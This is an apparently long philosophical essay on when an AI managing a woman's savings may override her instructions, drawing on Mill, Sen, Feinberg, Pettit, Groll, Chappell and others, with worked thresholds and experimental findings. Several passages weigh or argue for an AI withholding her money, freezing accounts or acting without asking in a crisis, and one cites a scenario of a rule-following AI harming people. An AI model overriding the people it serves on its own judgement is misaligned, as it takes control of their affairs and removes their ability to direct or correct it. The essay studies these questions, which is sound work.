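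*Scanlon on substantive responsibility* argues, against Scanlon, that the value of a person's opportunities depends partly on how well placed she is, given her dispositions, to get the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones. For example, a casino next door gives most people another way to spend an evening, but it endangers a man who cannot stop gambling. Closing it might improve his opportunities even though it removes one of them.

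In the chapter on individuality in *On Liberty*, Mill also compares judgement to a muscle that grows stronger only with use. If running a workshop, even one that failed, raised the woman's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7, each later decision of this size that the AI left to her would be worth 1 more. Practice helps less with decisions that people make only once, such as what to do with a pension, because they never get to use what they learned.

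Mill also values judgement apart from the better decisions it leads to. He accepts that other people might guide someone along a good path and keep her out of harm's way, but asks what she would then be worth as a human being. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn and try cases, and thinks replacing people with them would be a considerable loss.

Sen makes a related point in *Development as Freedom* (1999), where he compares two people who eat equally little, one who is fasting and one who has no food. He argues that the difference matters because the person who is fasting could have eaten. Similarly, the woman might stay in her present job because she thought about leaving and decided not to, or because the AI refused to send the money. Her days would be the same either way, but on Sen's view her life would be better if she had chosen to stay, since choosing is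 itself part of living well. He also accepts that more options can bewilder people and make them worse off.

In *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), the philosopher Thomas Hurka tries to explain why options that a person turns down could add anything to her life. Suppose one woman chooses to open a workshop from among ten possible careers, and another opens one because no other career is available to her. The first woman has also chosen not to be a nurse, a teacher or any of the rest, so more of what is true of her life is her own doing. If shaping the world intentionally is good in itself, she has more of that good, even if the other nine careers were all worse. On this argument, a career she has never heard of adds nothing, because she cannot reject it, and a choice between nine shades of paint for the shop door adds very little.

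### Adding choice to the calculation

A consequentialist can represent these reasons by a single term, *k*, the value of the woman's settling the matter herself. It may be part of her welfare or a separate good, since the arithmetic is the same. With the earlier stakes of 10 units, acting on the AI's own view is still worth 10(2*q* − 1), but complying with her choice is now worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1) + *k*, which is more if

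*p* > *q* − *k*/10.

With *q* at 0.7 and *k* at 1, the threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The AI should therefore comply with someone it considers a slightly worse judge than itself. This reason to defer remains as the AI's predictions improve. Even an AI certain of its view would comply with anyone whose accuracy was above 0.9.

*k* makes less difference when the stakes are higher. If the two options differ by *S* units instead of 10, the threshold is *q* − *k*/*S*.

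| Difference between the options (*S*) | Threshold if *k* is always 1 | Threshold if *k* is a tenth of *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.699 | 0.60 |

A fixed *k* protects small choices well but barely protects large ones. That seems backwards, since most people would rather give up control of their lunch than of their career. If *k* grows in proportion to the stakes, large choices get as much protection as small ones, but that exact rate is hard to justify.

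A modest *k* also does little to restrain an overconfident AI. The earlier AI, which was 90% confident when its evidence supported only 60%, would comply with a woman whose accuracy was 0.7 only if *k* were above 2.

The new term also affects what the AI should do after asking. Without it, a welfare-maximiser never did worse by asking her and then deciding for itself than by promising to comply. But Scanlon's reasons are reasons to want the outcome to depend on her answer, and it does not if the AI would keep the money invested whatever she said. If her accuracy is 0.65, a promise to comply is worth 4.5 to her, while an AI that would ignore the answer "sell" gives her 4.

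If she says "sell", the AI calculates that staying invested is still worth about 1.1 more to her than selling, slightly more than the 1 she gains by deciding. If it reconsiders at that point, it will break its promise. She gets the benefit of deciding only if the AI keeps its promise even when it calculates that breaking it would be better for her.

### What people pay to decide, and how they feel afterwards

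*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment that comes close to measuring *k* in money. Participants were paired, and one person in each pair started with the right to choose a project that would pay them both if it succeeded. Whoever held this right also decided how much effort to put in. More effort cost money but made success more likely. The holder could hand the right to her partner, and she stated the minimum effort she would require from the partner to do so. At that minimum, she should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

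Each of those alternatives amounts to a gamble with known payments and probabilities. Bartling and colleagues later offered participants the same gambles with no decision right attached, and measured the sure sum that each was worth to them. Suppose a participant had treated keeping control and handing it over as equal, but then valued the gamble from keeping it at 20 and the gamble from handing it over at 23. Control must have been worth about 3 to her. On average, participants valued the gamble from handing over control about 17% more highly than the one from keeping it. The gap was larger when more was at stake, which is some evidence against a fixed *k*.

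The design removes instrumental value because the payments and probabilities are the same in both parts. Later experiments in France and Japan found that the result was not explained by a desire for power over the partner or a desire to escape the partner's power. If that is right, people may mind losing a decision to an AI as much as losing it to another person.

However, paying for something does not prove that it benefits the buyer, as the employees who bought dominated health plans showed. A desire theorist can count control as a benefit if people still want it when well informed, while for a hedonist the answer depends on how people feel once they have it.

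*Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) analysed 19 interviews with parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew or limited life support. In the nine American cases the parents had made the decision, and in the ten French cases the doctors had. American parents often spoke of guilt, and one mother felt that she had taken part in an execution. None of the French parents mentioned guilt.

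Neither group was fully content with its role. One American mother was angry that doctors had not asked her before cutting into her baby, but wondered how they had got her to agree to end the treatment. A French mother preferred the doctors to decide, but thought they should not decide alone when to stop.

The two groups also differed in other ways. The American parents saw more changes of medical staff, for instance, and the French parents seem to have received less information. Botti and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which Cornell students imagined being the parent of Julie, a premature baby with a brain haemorrhage. In the first, with 177 students, some chose whether to withdraw treatment. Others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw it, and the doctors either explained the alternative or did not mention it. The students answered on a scale from 1 to 9. The averages below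 leave out those who chose to continue treatment, but including them made little difference.

| | Chose to withdraw | Doctors decided and explained the alternative | Doctors decided without mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 7.35 | 6.61 | 7.53 |
| Confidence that the decision was best | 6.77 | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| Liked having (or not having) to decide | 1.60 | 6.54 | 5.77 |
| Would rather have had the other role | 2.74 | 4.76 | 4.48 |

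The students who chose felt worse than those whose doctors explained their decision, although they were more confident that the best decision had been made. They strongly disliked having to choose, but were less willing to swap roles. Students who were never told about the alternative felt about as bad as those who chose.

In a second experiment the doctors continued the treatment, and choosers again felt worse than non-choosers (6.97 and 6.25). In a third, the doctors said that the only thing left to do was withdraw treatment, and choosers and non-choosers felt about equally bad (6.81 and 6.89). Botti and colleagues conclude that people suffer more from a bad outcome when they think they caused it, and that the doctors' statement made the choosers feel less responsible.

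If *k* is measured only by feelings, it was negative for these choosers. In the savings example, a *k* of −1 would raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. But the participants were students who reported their feelings about an imaginary baby minutes after reading about her, so the experiments cannot show how bereaved parents fare in the long run. The choice was also about the baby's life rather than the chooser's own.

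The result does not apply directly to the workshop. According to earlier research that Botti and colleagues cite, people also get more pleasure from a good outcome when they feel they caused it. Because the decision was hers, the woman might therefore feel worse if the workshop failed and prouder if it succeeded. A list theorist could not judge from either feeling whether directing her own life was good for her.

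### When neither option is better

The calculations so far assume that one option is better for the woman, even if nobody knows which. Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that two options can instead be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, as with careers in medicine and architecture.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the usual test for telling such cases apart from ties. Suppose the woman cannot say whether the workshop or her present job would be better, and her employer then offers her a raise of $200 a year. If the two options had been equal, the raise would make the job better, so if she still thinks neither is better, they were not equal.

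On Chang's view, a person in this position can commit herself to one of the options, and her commitment gives her a reason to pursue it that she did not have before. If the woman commits herself to life as a bicycle mechanic, that becomes the life she has most reason to choose. The AI could not have discovered this beforehand by studying her more closely, because it was not yet true. It might have predicted that she would commit herself, but a correct prediction would not have given her the reason.

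Commitment settles which option to choose only when the merits of the options leave that open, so the woman could not give herself a good reason to buy a dominated health plan just by committing to it.

An AI that cared only about welfare might conclude that it could pick either life for her, since neither is worse. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says a coin toss is permissible when options are uncertain or cannot be compared at all, but not when they are on a par, as these lives are. Wang disagrees about minor choices, such as between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, and sees nothing wrong with making them at random. But Wang agrees that picking arbitrarily often seems out of place in serious choices, and that people can form a preference by deliberating, without learning anything new. The woman may already have formed one by the time she asks for her money. If so, keeping it invested would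 leave her with the life she has less reason to lead.

Some philosophers reply that hard choices are hard only because people do not know which option is better. If so, there is an answer before anyone chooses, and an AI might find it. Wang's counterexample is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still seem hard. The counterexample is plausible but not decisive, because he might still not have known how much each consideration should count.

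An AI may also be unable to recognise that two options are on a par. As Wang explains, a system that scores every option on one scale always ranks one option higher or ranks the two equal. It could instead list every option that no other option beats in all respects. But that list can include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, so the presence of two options on it does not show that choosing between them is hard. The AI's 70% confidence that the woman should stay invested may therefore come partly from scoring both lives on one scale.

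Suppose the AI allows a 60% chance that the two lives are on a par, and applies its 70% confidence only to the remaining 40%. If choosing between lives on a par affects her welfare only through *k*, the threshold becomes 0.7 − 1/(10 × 0.4) = 0.45. The AI should then comply even if she does slightly worse than chance when one life is better. Treating parity as no difference is a simplification, but the example shows that even a small value of choosing matters more when it is possible that neither life is better.

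Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices and bring in a human when one arises. Wang doubts this will be enough in many settings. For example, a self-driving car has no time to ask how to trade one person's risk against another's, but an AI selling investments usually has time to ask.

Involving the woman in the decision achieves little if the AI has already steered her towards an answer. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting* for a future and *drifting* into it. A person opts when she confronts what she is taking on and giving up, and drifts when she gets there through inertia or circumstance, as the woman did during her eight years in the provider's fund. Either kind of life might turn out well or badly, because the distinction concerns only how she came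 to lead it.

Ji worries that AI can weaken people's ability to choose while they still appear to be choosing, for instance by ranking careers so that one future looks more certain than it is. An AI could therefore follow every instruction the woman gives and still deprive her of much of what *k* is supposed to represent.

### Maximising autonomy

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences* that valuing autonomy is a different view about what to optimise, not a reason to reject consequentialism. A consequentialist who values autonomy can defer to what people want for their own lives instead of to a theory of welfare, even when they choose something plainly imprudent, such as satisfying a weak wish today at the expense of a strong one later.

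Chappell thinks people who see autonomy as an objection to consequentialism tend to consider only the person who would be acted upon. In the trolley case, they say respect for autonomy requires deferring to the man on the bridge about his body. They forget that the five people on the track also have wishes about what happens to their own bodies.

Critics object that, in the savings case, this would allow the AI to block the woman's withdrawal to protect other people's choices. Suppose the AI learns that if her workshop fails, newspapers will report it and the government will forbid AIs to carry out such orders for anyone. With *k* at 1 for each person, blocking her withdrawal loses 1 and preserves thousands. She has not wronged the other savers, and the government would be restricting them, but she would lose control of her money for their sake.

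The same problem can arise within one life. If losing her savings would prevent the woman from making several later choices she cares about, an AI that maximised her autonomy over her lifetime might overrule her now. Deferring to imprudent choices, as Chappell is willing to do, would rule this out only if the AI gives her present choice priority over her future ones instead of adding them all up.

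Chappell accepts such trade-offs in theory, but replies that there is a strong practical case for negative rights, which forbid others from using a person's body without permission. Positive rights, which would require everyone else to ensure that a person's body fares as she wishes, would be much harder to satisfy. He also warns that killing one to save five may in practice undermine both autonomy and well-being.

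This is a good reply for the savings case as it would probably arise. The AI's forecast about newspapers and legislation would be unreliable, and few people would trust their money to an AI that blocked withdrawals to influence the law. But much of this practical case for leaving the woman alone would disappear if the AI could forecast reliably and override people without their finding out.

Other consequentialists give each agent the goal of minimising its own overriding of people, rather than everyone's. The AI would then have no reason to block the woman's withdrawal to prevent government interference. But it would still block the withdrawal if that were the only way to avoid overriding five other customers itself next year.

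A critic may say that all of these replies misunderstand autonomy, because we should respect each person's decisions rather than maximize autonomy. Chappell answers that this assumes a moral difference between interfering with someone and failing to protect her, and that valuing autonomy does not by itself establish that difference. He seems right. Only a constraint could require the AI to send the woman her money even if thousands of other people lost choices as a result.

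## Respect for choice as a limit on pursuing good outcomes

A constraint of this kind needs a justification that does not depend on how well people choose. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) bases one on a comparison with countries. We accept that Peru has a right to govern its own territory, and that a neighbour would not gain a right to take over Peru's ports just because it could run them better. Feinberg proposes that we also think of a competent adult as sovereign over a territory of her own.

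### What belongs to a person

That territory includes her body, her privacy, her land and possessions, and the decisions that shape her life, such as what career to enter and whom to marry. Feinberg holds that her consent is both necessary and sufficient on these matters. If she wants to be sterilised and a surgeon is willing to operate, she needs nobody else's approval. The surgeon may refuse, because he is sovereign too. An AI that only gave advice could similarly decline to write the woman's business plan, which would leave her free to write it herself. But the AI in the savings case is holding her money. Refusing to release it would be less like the surgeon's refusal than like a cloakroom attendant keeping her coat because he thinks she is better off without it.

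Sovereignty is all or nothing, so one foreign fishing boat infringes a country's sovereignty just as a squadron of jets over the capital does, though less seriously. Feinberg therefore advises liberals who accept seat-belt laws to draw the border of personal sovereignty around only the major decisions, rather than defend the laws as small invasions that are worth the extra safety. This avoids having to choose a size for *k*, because decisions inside the border get full protection whatever is at stake.

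Feinberg distinguishes four views of how a person's right to decide relates to her own good, and they imply different answers in the savings case.

| The right to decide | What the AI does if it expects the workshop to harm her |
|---|---|
| exists only so far as it promotes her good | Overrides her if it is confident enough |
| always serves her good on balance | Sends the money, because interfering must cost her more than it saves |
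| is basic, and takes precedence over her good | Sends the money |
| has the same standing as her good | Weighs one against the other |

Comparing *p* with *q* belongs to the first view, and adding *k* gives something close to the fourth. The second view would be convenient for Mill, who wanted to reduce harm and also to oppose all paternalism, but Feinberg points out that Mill could not show it to be true in every case. Feinberg prefers the third view.

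To make it plausible, he asks readers to imagine being the person who is stopped. She will be glad to be corrected if she has a fact wrong, but not to have the AI's judgement replace hers if they disagree about what is good for her or which risks are worth taking. If she is knowingly giving up some of her own good for a cause, telling her that she will be worse off is no objection, because she has already accepted that. Even someone who later regrets her choice may still not wish that someone had forced her to choose differently.

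### A will that settles the matter

Stephen Darwall's *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006) explains what is wrong with benefiting a competent adult against her wishes. He distinguishes caring for someone, which means wanting her life to go well, from respecting her, which means recognising her authority to make certain demands. A father who makes his toddler wear a coat does the child no wrong. If another father hides his forty-year-old daughter's car keys because the roads are icy, he may care about her just as much, but she can rightly object that the decision was hers, even if the roads are as bad as he thinks.

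Daniel Groll, in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), describes two ways this authority might affect other people's reasons. They might treat a person's will as one consideration among others, perhaps a very weighty one, or as settling the matter, so that considerations about her own good no longer count for or against doing what she says. Groll calls the second *structurally decisive* and argues that we should treat a competent adult's will this way in her own affairs.

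The term *k* makes her will only a weight in the AI's calculation. However large *k* is, the AI adds it to an estimate of her welfare and sends the money because the total favours sending it. Setting *k* at a million would make the AI comply in almost every case that concerned the woman alone, but it would also give the AI an enormous reason to override one customer to protect two others.

On Groll's view, the AI may still argue with her before she decides. If her brother has guaranteed her lease, the risk to his house is still a reason for caution, because her choice excludes only reasons about her own good.

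The AI's reason for sending the money affects what it will do next time. An AI that complied because it had calculated that this workshop was worth the risk would refuse if the forecast got slightly worse.

### The patient who is afraid

In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) makes a related criticism of Russell's proposal that AI should satisfy people's preferences. Suppose a patient declines a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, even though she knows it would be best for her overall. Wright argues that an AI built on economists' model of choice can explain her refusal only as a mistake that better information would correct. It may then decide that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. If she has a strong preference against manipulation, the AI will at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine.

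A Kantian would say that the patient has made her own happiness her goal and knows the treatment would serve it, but is giving in to fear. She has not willed the treatment in any sense. Wright thinks an AI should first respect her refusal and only then help her overcome the fear. The preference-satisfying AI would also help with the fear, but in order to get her to accept the treatment, and it would value her agreement only as a means to her overall good.

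The claim about economists' models seems hasty. With Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, an AI can represent someone as wanting one thing and doing another out of fear, without assuming that she lacks information. But this makes Wright's main worry more pressing, because an AI that classifies her fear as a bias has more reason to discount her refusal, unless something other than her preferences restrains the AI.

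Kantian respect does not always protect choice, though. Kant thought that someone who ends her life to escape pain treats her own rational nature as a mere means. Arneson objects in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that this view would require a dying patient to endure months of agony because she can still do crossword puzzles. Respect for a person's rational nature can therefore forbid a choice that respect for her sovereignty would protect. Designers who want an AI to respect people would have to decide which kind of respect they mean.

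### A conflict that better measurement does not remove

So far, welfare and choice have conflicted because people choose badly or because AIs are too sure of their estimates. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, finds that they still conflict when neither is the case.

Two people have the same illness, which puts each of them at a welfare level of 0. One medicine will cure one of them completely and leave the other ill, with an equal chance for each. Another will certainly give both a partial recovery. Treating the chance as a coin toss, the results are:

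| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Risky medicine | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 |
| Safe medicine | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

Each patient can expect 5 on average from either medicine, so their preferences depend on their attitude to risk. Both are rational, know all the relevant facts and care only about their own welfare.

Suppose both people like risk and prefer the risky medicine. Cibinel assumes that if everyone affected prefers a policy under these conditions, that policy is better. He also assumes that a policy can be better only if its outcome is better in at least one case, here heads or tails, and that when two people have the same attitude to risk, it makes no difference which of them gets the 10. It follows that one person getting 10 and the other 0 is a better outcome than both getting 5.

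Now suppose that both patients dislike risk and prefer the safe medicine. The same assumptions then imply that 5 and 5 is better than 10 and 0. But a welfarist has to rank outcomes by welfare alone, and the welfare figures have not changed. Any such ranking will go against what at least one of these pairs of patients unanimously prefers. A utilitarian who adds up welfare gets 10 for every outcome and calls the medicines equally good, which disregards both pairs' preferences. Measuring welfare perfectly would not help, because the figures in the example are already exact.

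The result concerns only deference to people's attitudes to risk, which is one part of autonomy, and it requires at least two people. If there were only one patient, 10 would be better than 5 and 5 better than 0, and a welfarist could consistently rank the gamble as she did. The problem therefore doesn't arise when the AI manages the woman's savings, but it would if the AI managed a fund for many people.

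Welfarists can also reject an assumption by claiming that only one attitude to risk is rational, or that amounts of welfare do not exist independently of people's attitudes to risk, so that the figures mean different things for the two pairs. Against the second claim, Cibinel argues that if you cared only about how someone in pain was faring, you would rather learn that she was in less pain and disliked risk than that she was in more pain and liked risk. He accepts that this does not conclusively refute the claim.

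Theories that give up welfarism have difficulties too. One such theory lets people's attitudes to risk determine how much their welfare counts. Suppose that raising someone's welfare from 0 to 2 counts as 2 if she is neutral about risk and 3 if she dislikes it, while raising it from 0 to 10 counts as 10 if she is neutral and 8 if she dislikes risk. If an AI can help only one of two such people, then on this theory it should choose the neutral person if either would be raised from 0 to 10, but the person who dislikes risk if either would be raised from 0 to 2. Neither decision involves any risk, so it is hard to see why attitudes to risk should affect it.

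Another option is to judge an outcome only by whether everyone preferred the policy that led to it. If both patients preferred a gamble that left them wretched, this rule would rank that result above one in which both flourished. Cibinel proves that, given his other assumptions, a theory must either let attitudes to risk affect decisions that involve no risk, or rank some outcomes differently even though everyone's welfare in them is the same.

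He is still inclined to reject welfarism, but he keeps a broadly consequentialist framework, so his result does not by itself support a constraint. People who accept constraints can also say that the patients should get the risky medicine because the decision is theirs, without claiming that 10 and 0 is a better outcome than 5 and 5.

### A power that the AI never uses

Sovereignty rules out an AI that overrides the woman, and Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason to object even to an AI that could override her but doesn't. On Pettit's conception of freedom, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because she gets her way only by his goodwill. Pettit calls the master's power *domination*, the power to interfere in someone's choices at one's own discretion.

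Suppose the AI can freeze the woman's account whenever it thinks that would be best for her, but in thirty years it never does, because she never asks for anything it considers bad enough. On Pettit's view, it has still dominated her throughout. She may have begun justifying purchases that were nobody else's business, or dropped plans she thought the AI would dislike, but Pettit's claim does not depend on such effects. Even if she had never heard of the power, she could spend her own money only because the AI allowed it.

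Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that a power reduces someone's freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. If the AI will certainly never freeze the account, the woman can do everything she could do if it had no power to freeze it. This objection is strong if the AI's character is fixed forever, but weaker for software, because the company that runs the AI can change its behaviour with an update.

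The domination would end only if the woman had some control over the AI's power, for example if she could move her money elsewhere without its agreement. Making the AI kinder or more accurate would not be enough. Pettit does not object to interference that a person controls, so the woman could ask the AI to freeze her account when she is being impulsive, as long as she could cancel the arrangement.

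This argument also applies to a welfare-maximising AI that nearly always complies. The AI sends the money only if it calculates that sending it is best, so the woman always depends on its estimate of what is good for her.

### Informed consent as an operating rule

An AI could respect sovereignty by following a rule of informed consent, under which it may do something in a person's affairs only if she wants it done and understands the consequences. This rule is simpler than measuring people's autonomy and maximising the total, which would bring back the trade-offs between one person's choices and another's. Because the AI's plan could unfold in several ways, she needs a rough idea of what it might do and how likely each possibility is. If informed consent is sufficient as well as necessary, then once she understands the consequences, the AI may not use her own good as a reason to withhold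 what is hers.

In the savings case, the AI would tell her about the tax charge and its own forecast, check that she understands, and then sell, even if she still disagrees with the forecast.

General permissions are harder to apply. If she once asked the AI to look after her savings, she agreed to let it reinvest them in ordinary ways, but hardly to let it buy her a bicycle shop. The AI can check with her whenever a plan goes beyond what she could have expected, though this means asking her more questions.

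Suppose she is drunk when she sends the instruction. On Feinberg's view, as Arneson explains it, a choice is protected only if it is voluntary enough, and the standard rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. The AI may therefore wait until she is sober. But an AI that expects a disaster could keep raising the standard until nobody met it. One safeguard is to make the test of capacity independent of the AI's opinion of the choice, even if this means the standard no longer rises as fully with the possible harm. The AI would then apply the same test of sobriety whether she wanted to deposit $50,000 or withdraw it.

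Arneson argues that the comparison with countries does not support a test of voluntariness at all. Nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico because the Mexican government bases its policies on false beliefs. If people are sovereign in the same way, their confused choices should have protection too. A defender of the test could answer that a foolish law is still a government's decision if it follows the proper procedure, whereas a drunken message may not express what the woman has decided. (Emergencies in which the AI cannot ask her at all raise a separate problem.)

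Manipulation can undermine consent even when the person is sober and competent. If the franchise salesman has been pressing the woman for a month, the AI can tell her what he left out and suggest that she decide when he is not there. If she still wants the workshop, the AI should sell it to her. If the AI itself steered her by selecting what she read, her agreement does not give it permission, even if she is sincere. Feinberg objects to manipulating people without their consent, even to give them more options later. But he allows them to consent to manipulation, so she could ask the AI to hide bicycle advertisements from her. The main difficulty is distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, since the AI could accuse any successful salesman of manipulating her. One test is whether she would withdraw her consent if she learned how he had obtained it.

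Her choices can also conflict. Suppose that last spring she told the AI to make her wait a month for any withdrawal over $5,000, and that today she wants all her money immediately. Respecting her choice then requires deciding which one governs. Feinberg thinks a sovereign person can bind herself, much as Canada's parliament could vote to join the United States. On his view, the AI should make her wait, but only because she made that commitment. It may not infer one from her questionnaire or from a forecast that she will regret the withdrawal. Arneson gives the example of young people who start smoking although they know that older smokers regret it. On the sovereignty view, their predictable regret doesn't give anyone the right to stop them.

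Feinberg takes this reasoning far enough to think that a rational adult might have the right to sell himself into slavery. By the same reasoning, the woman could tell the AI to manage her money forever and ignore anything she says later. Pettit would object that she had given herself a master. Designers who find both philosophers persuasive would have to choose between them in this case, but they can allow a month's delay without choosing, since she can still get her money by waiting.

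When an action affects other people, the AI has to work out whose consent it needs. Feinberg holds that a person's territory includes the decisions that directly and primarily affect her own interests. He describes a bachelor who works hard all day and drinks himself into a stupor alone every night. The man could be doing more for the economy, and his colleagues may be sad about him, but these effects are too indirect to give anyone else a say. A policeman who is drunk on duty, by contrast, directly affects other people. Similarly, the AI needs the consent of anyone who owns part of the savings, but not of a rival workshop that might lose customers. The consent rule doesn't specify whose consent is needed, so the AI also has to know what belongs to whom, and people sometimes disagree about this.

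### Large harms that the rule permits

A welfarist can accept all these refinements and still object to what the rule permits when it works as intended. A calm, competent man might tell the AI to put his whole pension into a company that is almost certainly worthless. He has understood the figures and says he likes a long shot. In this example, the better option is worth 1,000 units of welfare and the worse one 0. The AI is 99% confident that he should keep the pension, and his own accuracy is no better than chance. Overriding him is then worth 990 units on average, and complying is worth 500. Unless deciding for himself is worth at least 490 units to him, the rule makes him worse off.

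Arneson argues that any right should give way if the consequences of upholding it are bad enough, because the same right protects something much more important in some cases than in others. A right against paternalism protects people from a government that dictates their religion, but it also protects a walker who refuses to wear bright clothing in the woods during hunting season. Arneson imagines that all the walkers know the danger and have bought insurance, and that hunters who shoot one by accident feel no guilt. He still thinks a law requiring bright clothing would be sensible, because wearing it is a very small burden and could save the walkers' lives.

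He adds an argument about fairness. Some people are worse at choosing than others through no fault of their own, and they tend to have worse lives. They would also gain the most from sensible paternalism. On this argument, a rule that always forbids interference favours people who are already good at running their lives.

Part of the disagreement is about welfare. Arneson admits that putting the right before the good is more plausible if a person's good is just the satisfaction of her desires, because giving some of it up then matters less morally. He thinks some lives are better than others whatever people want, so on his view giving up some of one's good matters more. The fairness argument also has a drawback that he does not weigh. If an AI overrode only the customers it rated as poor choosers, people who were already worse off would also lose control of their affairs.

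The objection seems to me strong against an absolute rule, but it leaves room for a right that only a very large harm can outweigh. Someone would still have to estimate the harm. If the AI does this itself, overconfidence will lead it to override people too often, as it did in the off-switch game. A regulator could instead specify the exceptions in advance, such as putting an entire pension into one unlisted company. An exception also need not mean a ban. According to Arneson, Feinberg himself opposed criminal punishment for harming oneself but accepted taxing cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Making the man wait a week is closer to such a tax than to a punishment.

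### Whether a rule-following AI is safe

Some people may favour a consent rule mainly because they want to keep powerful AI under control. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, warns that following moral rules does not make an AI safe. Deontological theories hold that what we must or may do does not depend mainly on how good the consequences are. Many deontologists think that the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than those for providing a similar benefit. But having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure, so this principle seems to forbid it unless the pleasure is dramatically greater than the pain.

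An AI that reached this conclusion might harm people. Suppose its rule is to commit as few violations as possible over its lifetime, and it expects people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings. D'Alessandro argues that it might then best follow this rule by killing or disabling the people alive now, before they can do so. A person who found that her moral theory recommended this would probably reject the theory, but he thinks we cannot rely on an AI to do the same.

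The consent rule would forbid this, provided it bars the AI from overriding anyone now, rather than requiring it to minimise its overrides over time. But the rule could still allow the AI to help a user poison somebody, since the user may want the result and understand it perfectly. The AI therefore needs other rules to protect people who are not giving the instructions.

Adding absolute prohibitions is not a simple solution either. D'Alessandro points out that nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI forbidden to take any such chance could do almost nothing. If it may instead act whenever the chance is below 1%, it has no basis for choosing when every option is above that level, even if one would cause a thousand deaths and another human extinction.

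In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes a way around this. The AI scores each option by multiplying the seriousness of each possible violation by its probability and rounding the result. It picks the option with the lowest score and considers other benefits only when options tie. Suppose that overriding one person counts as 1 and the AI rounds to the nearest tenth. A 2% chance that it has misheard the woman counts as 0.02, which rounds to zero, so it can carry out her instruction. A software update with a 2% chance of overriding 1,000 customers counts as 20, so the AI may not install it if another option has a lower score. When every option has a high score, the AI can still choose the lowest.

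Barrington acknowledges that an AI would have a motive to look for loopholes, so its designers would have to state its duties precisely. That will be difficult for a duty that depends on whether someone "understands" the consequences.

He also gives a reason to include prohibitions even if absolutism is false. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people, the AI is much more likely to be faulty than right. This argument gives less support to a ban on overriding one person's choice, because people often choose badly and the AI may well be correct. But an AI that decided to override millions of people at once would deserve much more suspicion.

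## Whether choice is inefficient in a crisis

Governments overrode the choices of millions of people during the COVID-19 pandemic when they closed businesses, limited gatherings and decided who would get a vaccine first. A common defence of such orders is that letting everyone choose is too slow or too wasteful in an emergency. In a July 2022 Pew Research Center poll, 46% of Americans said that the national response had given too little priority to respecting individuals' choices, 30% said the right amount and 23% said too much. The legal scholar Govind Persad (2024) cites these figures in *Is There a Place for Choice in Crisis Response?* but warns that polls are not ethical authorities. The figures show that many people care about the question, which is a reason to examine the arguments.

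There are at least five ways in which choice might work badly in a crisis, and they do not all concern the same people.

| What might go wrong | Whose welfare is at stake |
|---|---|
| There is no time to ask | Mainly the chooser's |
| Fear or poor information makes people choose badly | Mainly the chooser's |
| One person's choice harms somebody else | Other people's |
| Choices that make sense one by one add up to a bad result | Everyone's, including the chooser's |
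| Scarce goods go to people who can pay instead of people in need | Other people's |

Only lack of time and bad judgement give an AI a reason to override someone purely for her own good. In the other cases somebody else has an interest too, so the decision is not hers alone, even if she is sovereign over her own affairs in Feinberg's sense.

### When asking takes time

Suppose the woman has not yet thought of opening a workshop, and one morning several banks fail. The price of her fund is dropping by the minute. The AI is 70% confident that she would be better off if it sold now, and selling would leave her either 10 units of welfare better off or 10 units worse off than holding. She is in a meeting and will not answer for an hour. Waiting for her answer would reduce her welfare by *c* units.

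Acting at once is still worth 10(2*q* − 1). Asking and complying is now worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1) − *c*, which is more only if

*p* > *q* + *c*/10.

| | Ordinary day | Familiar crisis | Unfamiliar crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence (*q*) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Cost of delay (*c*) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy she needs for asking to be better | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.65 |
| Value of acting at once | 4 | 4 | 1 |
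| Value of asking, if *p* is 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

In a familiar crisis, the delay raises the threshold to 0.9, so for most people the AI should sell without asking. If *c* were above 3, the AI should not wait for an answer even from someone who never made a mistake.

But a crisis can also make the AI less confident. If it learned about markets from decades in which banks did not fail, its confidence that she should sell might fall to 0.55. With *c* at 1, the threshold is then 0.65, lower than on an ordinary day. A crisis can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for overriding her.

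This assumes that the AI notices how little it knows. If it still takes its accuracy to be 0.7 when it has fallen to 0.55, it will set the threshold for asking at 0.8 instead of 0.65. It will then override everyone whose accuracy is between 0.65 and 0.8, all of whom would have done better if it had asked. But the woman has not lived through a banking collapse either. If the crisis lowers her accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6, the AI should act on its own view, even though that view is barely better than a guess.

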